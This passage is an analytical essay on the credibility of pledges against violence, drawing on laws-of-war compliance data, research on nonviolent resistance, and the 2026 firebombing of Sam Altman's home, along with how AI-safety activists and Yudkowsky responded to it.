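Treaties on the conduct of war provide the largest record of shared pledges under pressure. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (James Morrow, 2007) covers wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow and his colleagues rated, on a four-step scale, how well each state obeyed the rules towards each opponent in nine areas, including prisoners of war, poison gas and the treatment of civilians. He then compared these ratings with whether each side had ratified the relevant treaty and how its opponent had behaved.

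States mostly treated their opponents as their opponents treated them, and this tendency was stronger when both had ratified a treaty. When only one side had ratified, it behaved better if it was a democracy, but ratification made little difference to how other governments behaved. Morrow thinks a democracy's ratification signals that it intends to comply, but that a dictator's does not.

Reciprocity can make conduct worse as well as better. Morrow's results suggest that if Arland and Bermark have both ratified a treaty on prisoners and Bermark starts killing prisoners, Arland's conduct is more likely to deteriorate than it would be without the treaty. Joint ratification helps most when neither side wants to be the first to break the rules. States that have both ratified a treaty behave rather like the flexible commanders, who cooperate with each other but not with anyone who fights.

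Reciprocity also requires an ability to retaliate. Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol against poison gas, but Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Ethiopia had none to use in return. Japan used gas against China, which also could not respond in kind, but not against American forces. The United States refrained from using gas in the Second World War, although it did not ratify the protocol until 1975. In these cases, the fear of retaliation seems to have mattered more than whether a state had joined the protocol.

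Selection is a serious problem for any study of treaties. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments usually obeyed it. Jana von Stein argued in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that most of them would have obeyed it anyway, because countries tended to accept the rule once they could already comply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied with a different method and still found that accepting the rule affected compliance.

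The same doubt applies to Morrow's finding about democracies, since a democracy that intended to mistreat prisoners might not have ratified. The doubt weakens his finding about reciprocity less. States that behave well by nature should do so whatever their opponents do, but in Morrow's data, when both states had ratified, each one's conduct depended more on the other's. But states that ratify the same treaties may also resemble each other in wealth or military strength, which could make retaliation easier for both.

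Some of the worst contrasts have explanations other than joint ratification. Germany and Britain were both parties to the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, and the Soviet Union was not. German forces let more than three million Soviet prisoners die, well over half of those they captured, while only a few percent of their British and American prisoners died. The difference in death rates fits the pattern for joint ratification, but Nazi racial ideology explains much more of it.

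Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco found in *Covenants without the Sword* (2006) that, in wars between states, countries that had ratified treaties against deliberately killing civilians killed no fewer of them than countries that had not. In Morrow's data, states also complied less with the rules on civilians and prisoners than with those on gas. Any soldier can shoot a prisoner, whatever his government has promised, and the other side may take it for official policy and retaliate. A gas attack usually needs orders from the top, so a government can prevent one more easily and its opponent can be surer who is to blame.

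A one-sided promise by Arland not to fire on hospitals may restrain its own army, but these results give little reason to expect Bermark to follow its example. If both ratify a treaty, they at least share a definition of a violation, and Bermark has something to lose if Arland stops complying. The obvious way to punish an army for killing prisoners is to kill captured soldiers from that army, but the 1929 convention forbade that too. States that keep the treaty therefore have to find another penalty, such as trials after the war, and can impose it only if they win.

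## The record of movements that renounce violence

A government that signs a treaty on prisoners can at least court-martial soldiers who break it. A protest movement can expel members, but it has no power over the many supporters it has never met. Suppose a movement for self-rule in Corvia's conquered region says armed revolt would be justified if peaceful methods failed. Because the movement has left others to judge whether that condition holds, any supporter who decides peaceful methods have failed can attack someone and quote the movement in his defence. A rival group that wants to drive Corvians out of the region can quote it too, if it is equally sure of its cause.

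The more supporters a movement has, the worse this problem becomes. If a movement has 100,000 supporters and one in 50,000 is ready to attack somebody, it should expect two attackers. They will tend to be the people most mistaken about what violence would achieve, which is another instance of the unilateralist's curse. Many movements have therefore renounced violence altogether, including some whose leaders thought their cause grave enough to justify it.

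### Nonviolence as a principle and as a strategy

*Principled Nonviolence* (Clements, 2015) explains that people renounce violence for different reasons. Followers of *principled nonviolence*, such as Mahatma Gandhi, think violence is wrong whatever it might achieve, and would rather suffer harm than inflict it. Others practise *strategic nonviolence* because they expect strikes, boycotts and marches to work better than violence. They need not be pacifists, and many are willing to command an army or police force once in power.

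A principled pledge of nonviolence is more credible than a strategic one, as long as others believe it is sincere, because a strategic pledge depends on a forecast of which method is more likely to succeed. Suppose a movement puts its chance of winning at 30 percent by peaceful means and 15 percent by force. It will predictably stay peaceful. If a crackdown then lowers those chances to 5 and 10 percent, the same reasoning favours force. Nelson Mandela later wrote that he had seen nonviolence as a tactic rather than an inviolable principle. In 1961, after South African police had shot demonstrators at Sharpeville and the government had banned the African National Congress, he helped found its armed wing. Clements sees a similar temptation in Syria, where peaceful protest met severe resistance.

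A movement that avoids violence only for tactical reasons can make the same public statements as one that does so on principle, so a principled movement may need to give something up to show that it is sincere. In February 1922, Gandhi called off his campaign of noncooperation with British rule at its height because a crowd at Chauri Chaura had set fire to a police station and killed 22 policemen. Many of his colleagues were dismayed. A leader who avoided violence only for tactical reasons might also have considered stopping, for fear of a British crackdown, but would have found it harder to give up so much over one incident.

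Strategic pledges have the advantage that outsiders don't have to know what the leaders privately believe. If a movement plainly depends on public sympathy, anyone can see that violence would hurt it. An absolute pledge also covers only those who share the belief behind it, and most people in a mass movement are not pacifists.

Renouncing violence can also invite abuse, as it did for the pacifists in the laboratory. But a movement that faces a modern army gives up little by disarming, since its weapons were unlikely to deter that army. And if the movement says that violence is wrong, not just that it would fail, violent supporters can't use its stated position to argue that violence is justified because it would work this time.

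### Chenoweth and Stephan's comparison

The best-known evidence that nonviolence works comes from a 2008 article and a 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel a foreign occupier or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, and violent ones 26 percent.

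In their book, Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as a success if it fully achieved its stated goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the result. They classified each campaign by its main method, so a "nonviolent" campaign could include some violence. They took most of the violent campaigns from lists of civil wars, which generally included only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They collected the nonviolent ones from histories of civil resistance and asked experts which campaigns they had missed.

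*Why Civil Resistance Works*, by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, attributes the higher success rate of nonviolent campaigns mainly to the number of people who take part. The average nonviolent campaign had more than 200,000 participants, compared with about 50,000 for violent ones. Old people and parents of small children can join a boycott, but few will join a guerrilla band. A large and varied crowd is also more likely to include relatives of the soldiers ordered to shoot at it, and those soldiers may refuse.

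Neither method worked well for secession. None of the four nonviolent secession campaigns in the data succeeded, and only four of the 41 violent ones did. The overall figures would therefore offer little reassurance to a region that wanted to leave Corvia.

### Criticisms and replies

Historians are less likely to record a peaceful campaign if the police crushed it in its first week. Suppose 100 peaceful campaigns begin, 30 succeed, and 43 of the 70 failures leave too little trace to be counted. The recorded success rate would be 30 out of 57, or 53 percent, when the true rate was 30 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan acknowledged that their data favoured mature campaigns. The list of civil wars has a similar gap because it leaves out rebels who were caught before 1,000 people had died. It's hard to know which gap is larger, so the 53 percent is not a forecast for a new campaign.

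People may also choose peaceful methods where they already expect to win, and take up arms where the government is too brutal for anything else. Chenoweth and Stephan replied that nonviolent campaigns kept their advantage after controlling for the type of government. In their 2008 article, among campaigns that faced violent repression, nonviolent ones were still about six times as likely to succeed fully as violent ones. These findings answer the simplest version of the objection, but organisers know things about their opponents that a data set does not record, such as whether the army is loyal, and that knowledge could affect both their choice of method and the result.

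Other critics object to what the study counts as nonviolent. It includes the Iranian revolution of 1977 to 1979, in which crowds burned banks and cinemas, and the first Palestinian intifada, which many people remember for its stone-throwing. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found that riots by unarmed civilians often accompanied moves towards democracy. During the Egyptian uprising of 2011, for example, crowds attacked police stations across the country. Defenders of the original study can reply that riots are more common once a government is losing control, so they may be a symptom of its weakness. They can also point out that the study compared mostly unarmed campaigns with armed ones. But that comparison gives little support to the stricter claim that a movement must prevent even stone-throwing.

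Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that about 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 percent since 2010. Governments may have learned how to wait out or divide a crowd. Campaigns had also become smaller, and they relied more on marches than on strikes. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent. Chenoweth argued that nonviolence still worked better than violence, because only 8 percent of violent campaigns had succeeded since 2010.

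None of these figures measures a pledge. They describe what campaigns mainly did, and a campaign can be peaceful without ever promising to be.

### How a violent fringe affects moderates

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two experimental studies of whether a few violent supporters help or harm the rest of a movement, and the results seem to conflict. In the first, from 2018, Americans read about a clash between anti-racist protesters and white nationalists. When the anti-racists had used violence, readers thought them less reasonable, supported them less, and supported the white nationalists more.

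In a 2022 study, 2,772 people read about moderate and radical groups within the animal rights or climate movement. They supported the moderate group more when the radical group used tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. A radical group with extreme demands but ordinary tactics did not increase that support.

The first experiment measured support for the people who had been violent, and the second measured support for a separate group that had not. A violent fringe may therefore help moderates if the public can tell them apart. Participants in the second experiment could do this easily, because the researchers described each group clearly and no opponent was trying to make them confuse the two.

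Evidence from real events is less encouraging for movements with a violent fringe. In May 2016, riots broke out in Barcelona over the eviction of squatters while a survey was under way. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza compared people who answered before the riots began with those who answered after, and found that support for the 15-M protest movement fell by about 12 percentage points. The drop was smaller among the movement's core supporters.

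Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests later gave the Democrats 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more of the presidential vote. He estimated the effect of violent protests using rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, because rain keeps people off the streets but has no other obvious connection with an election seven months later. By this estimate, the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, a shift that was bad for a movement seeking civil rights laws and probably large enough to decide the election.

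An armed group alongside a peaceful campaign may do less harm than this suggests. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found in 2015 that such groups had no consistent direct effect on whether nonviolent campaigns succeeded. But the armed groups tended to reduce participation, and high participation was the main advantage of nonviolence.

### Provoked and planted violence

If violence discredits a movement, its opponents have a reason to cause it. A movement that has publicly renounced violence is easier to discredit, because a single breach makes its leaders look like liars or fools. The leaders therefore have to keep every participant from violence, since their opponents need only one person to throw something.

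In 1970, two students at Hobart College in New York state firebombed an office of the army's training programme. A man they knew as Tommy the Traveler had encouraged radicals at the college to use violence and shown some of them how to make firebombs. He turned out to be working for the local sheriff. At a summit in Montebello, Quebec, in 2007, union marchers confronted three masked men, one of them holding a rock, and accused them of being police. The Quebec police later admitted that the men were officers but denied sending them to start trouble.

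The marchers at Montebello could expose the undercover officers partly because the march had a simple rule that nobody should have a rock. In a crowd where some people thought rocks were acceptable, the officers would have blended in. A strict pledge makes a planted attack more damaging, but it also makes the attacker easier to spot.

Opponents can also discredit a movement without violence. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Game Theory & Nonviolent Resistance* describes how the FBI bugged King's home, offices and hotel rooms. The FBI found no evidence of communist influence on him, but kept trying to turn donors, church leaders and journalists against him.

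### Using nonviolence to provoke repression

Movements that renounce violence can exploit their opponents' conduct, but an opponent who knows their methods can prepare for them. Laurie Pritchett, the police chief in Albany, Georgia, had read about Martin Luther King Jr.'s methods when King campaigned there in 1961 and 1962. He told his officers to avoid violence in public and sent arrested protesters to jails in surrounding counties so that they could not fill his own. The campaign achieved little.

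The organisers of the 1963 protests in Birmingham, Alabama, expected the police commissioner, Eugene "Bull" Connor, to overreact. King wrote from the city's jail that direct action was meant to "create such a crisis and foster such a tension" that the city would have to negotiate. Connor's men used dogs and high-pressure hoses on marchers, many of them children, in front of news cameras. Business leaders then agreed to desegregate lunch counters and other facilities.

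Like the Kosovo guerrillas, the Birmingham organisers deliberately created the conditions for outsiders to intervene. But the guerrillas attacked policemen, and villagers who had not volunteered suffered the reprisals. The marchers in Birmingham were nonviolent and mostly risked their own safety.

The essay *Backfire* (2018) argues that organisers who court a violent response must have achievable goals, obtain free and informed consent, and protect minors. Birmingham is a hard case by that standard. Its organisers recruited schoolchildren partly because adults could lose their jobs for marching, and pictures of those children did much to win the campaign.

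The tactic needs an opponent who loses control and an audience that cares. Pritchett kept control when he faced King. A government can also deny a movement its audience by keeping cameras away, as Indonesia had largely done in East Timor until foreign journalists witnessed and filmed the 1991 massacre.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026, activists who believe that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity had to address whether a grave cause justifies violence. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It set fire to an outside gate but hurt nobody. Police arrested him soon afterwards at OpenAI's headquarters, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans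 worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that he was carrying kerosene and a document describing a plan to kill Altman and referring to humanity's "impending extinction".

The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's CEO pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). He also faces federal charges. In June, police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel and who they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). In July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

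Critics quickly blamed the people who warn about extinction. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that "doomers" should look hard at "what they have helped incite". Others replied that AI executives, including Altman, have issued similar warnings. An opinion article on dossier.today accepted that the movement's leaders sincerely condemned the attack, but argued that this still left them in a "logical trap". It asked when patience becomes a moral failure if everyone is about to die and lawful methods have failed.

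A warning that AI may kill everyone is a factual claim and does not by itself permit violence. Justifying a firebombing also requires the premises that violence is allowed when the stakes are high enough and that this attack would help. The attacker could have taken the warning from the movement, but he would have had to supply the other two premises himself. If he was psychotic at the time, he may not have reasoned from premises at all.

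### Yudkowsky's reply

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that unlawful violence could not prevent the disaster he fears. A company that lost an executive would appoint another, and if a company closed, its researchers would move to rivals and the chips would go to other buyers. In his view, a ban has to work everywhere, because a superhuman AI built in Iceland would be as deadly as one built in California. He compares a desperate attacker to a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not help the child however certain the parent was about the cancer.

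Yudkowsky supports the use of force, but only under law. He proposes a treaty under which governments would collect the specialised chips that AI needs in a limited number of supervised data centres. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would destroy it with conventional weapons. He thinks this differs from street violence because people can predict it and avoid it. People who pay a tax, even an unjust one, know that the tax authorities will not send armed police after them. Lawful force also comes from few enough sources that people can learn the rules of each, which would be impossible if any angry stranger might use force.

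His principle therefore covers who may use force as well as when, much as a narrower declaration or an outside body would have taken the judgment away from Bermark. Opponents have still misused it. Yudkowsky complains that they turned his article proposing airstrikes on rogue data centres into a call to bomb data centres in general. He says he stated the threat plainly so that no government would misread it and end up in a war. Plain wording helps to deter a government, but here it also gave his critics a sentence to quote without its conditions.

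Commenters on the essay objected that states can be capricious too. One cited England's civil war, in which Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules the king had broken. On this view, force is legitimate because those who use it follow known rules, and a state may follow them less faithfully than its opponents. Another commenter, who lives in Russia, wrote that some laws there are so broad that nobody can avoid breaking them, which lets the government punish whomever it likes.

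Yudkowsky had limited his claim to well-functioning states, so these examples do not refute it. They are a bigger problem for his treaty, which Russia and other states with weak courts would need to apply predictably. They also do not justify a lone attacker. If predictability makes force legitimate, a man with a firebomb uses force less legitimately than almost any government, since nobody can know beforehand whom he will attack or how to avoid him.

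Other commenters questioned whether violence must fail. Yudkowsky cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements do better, especially in countries with functioning police, and several readers asked which statistics he meant. The campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied tried to topple governments or win independence, so they are an imperfect guide to a campaign for a treaty. One commenter who had reviewed research on protests was 90 percent confident that peaceful protests work and 80 percent confident that violent ones probably do not, but had found no good direct evidence on movements that mix the two. Another argued that even local, lawful measures could be useful if they delayed superhuman AI by a few months, and an extremist could make the same argument for violence. The best answer is probably that violence would lose more time than it gained, because it would frighten away the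 politicians and voters a treaty needs. The evidence from Barcelona and 1968 supports this prediction but does not prove it.

Every strategic pledge against violence has a weakness, which is that it depends on a forecast that violence will fail. Some readers asked whether Yudkowsky would approve of terrorism if it did work. He said no, and pointed to his older essay arguing that ends do not justify means among humans. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* is more explicit. It also calls violence ineffective, but adds, "It would be immoral even if it were effective." A movement can give both reasons, since the moral one still applies if the forecast changes and the strategic one may persuade a listener who has stopped caring about morality.

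### Taunts and the price of someone else's crime

Some supporters of faster AI development had taunted the activists, before and after the attack, for not being violent if they really believed their own warnings. Yudkowsky treats the taunts as a signal. People who thought that violence would slow AI down would be afraid of it, so those who invite it must expect it to help their side. The inference is reasonable, although some of the taunters may only have wanted to call the activists insincere. (A commenter pointed out that one of the posts Yudkowsky quoted was a joke that made the same point as he did.)

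*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay written before the April 2026 attack, warned that once the public associates a movement with violence, an opponent could stage an attack and blame the movement, which would struggle to prove its innocence. There is no evidence that an opponent staged the April attack.

Yudkowsky also describes a dilemma for the public. If a movement never suffers for violence that its leaders disown, leaders could secretly send attackers and then condemn them. If it always suffers, its opponents gain by provoking an unstable person to violence. The public could avoid both problems by judging the movement on what its leaders did beforehand, such as whether they had banned talk of violence and enforced the ban. That record is harder to fake than a condemnation issued the next day, and an opponent's provocation cannot change it.

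### What a pledge can do about individuals

Two small groups could point to a record of renouncing violence. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development and rejects all illegal action, said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public forum over about two years and had no other role. The Decoder (2026) reported that moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. Stop AI, which blocks doors and accepts arrest, has had a policy of nonviolence from the start and counts attacks on property as violence. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that, according to the group, he joined its online forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When told firmly that it would, he stopped posting, several months before the attack.

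The rule kept him from using the forum to look for approval or accomplices, but it could not change his mind. Once he went quiet, the group had no further chance to persuade him.

Stop AI had already learned that even a founder may not keep a group's pledge of nonviolence. Sam Kirchner, who helped start the group in 2024, reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during an internal dispute in 2025 and allegedly assaulted one of its leaders. He then disappeared. In November, callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. The group removed him, and he was still missing in April 2026. Some members had liked to cite Chenoweth and Stephan's book, so the group knew the strategic case for nonviolence.

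Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic warnings can radicalise anxious young people even without a call to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy machines. He added that the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly thought her group should give people "something other than violence to do". It is impossible to know whether that would have kept Kirchner or Moreno-Gama peaceful, since Kirchner had spent more than a year organising nonviolent protests before he gave up on them.
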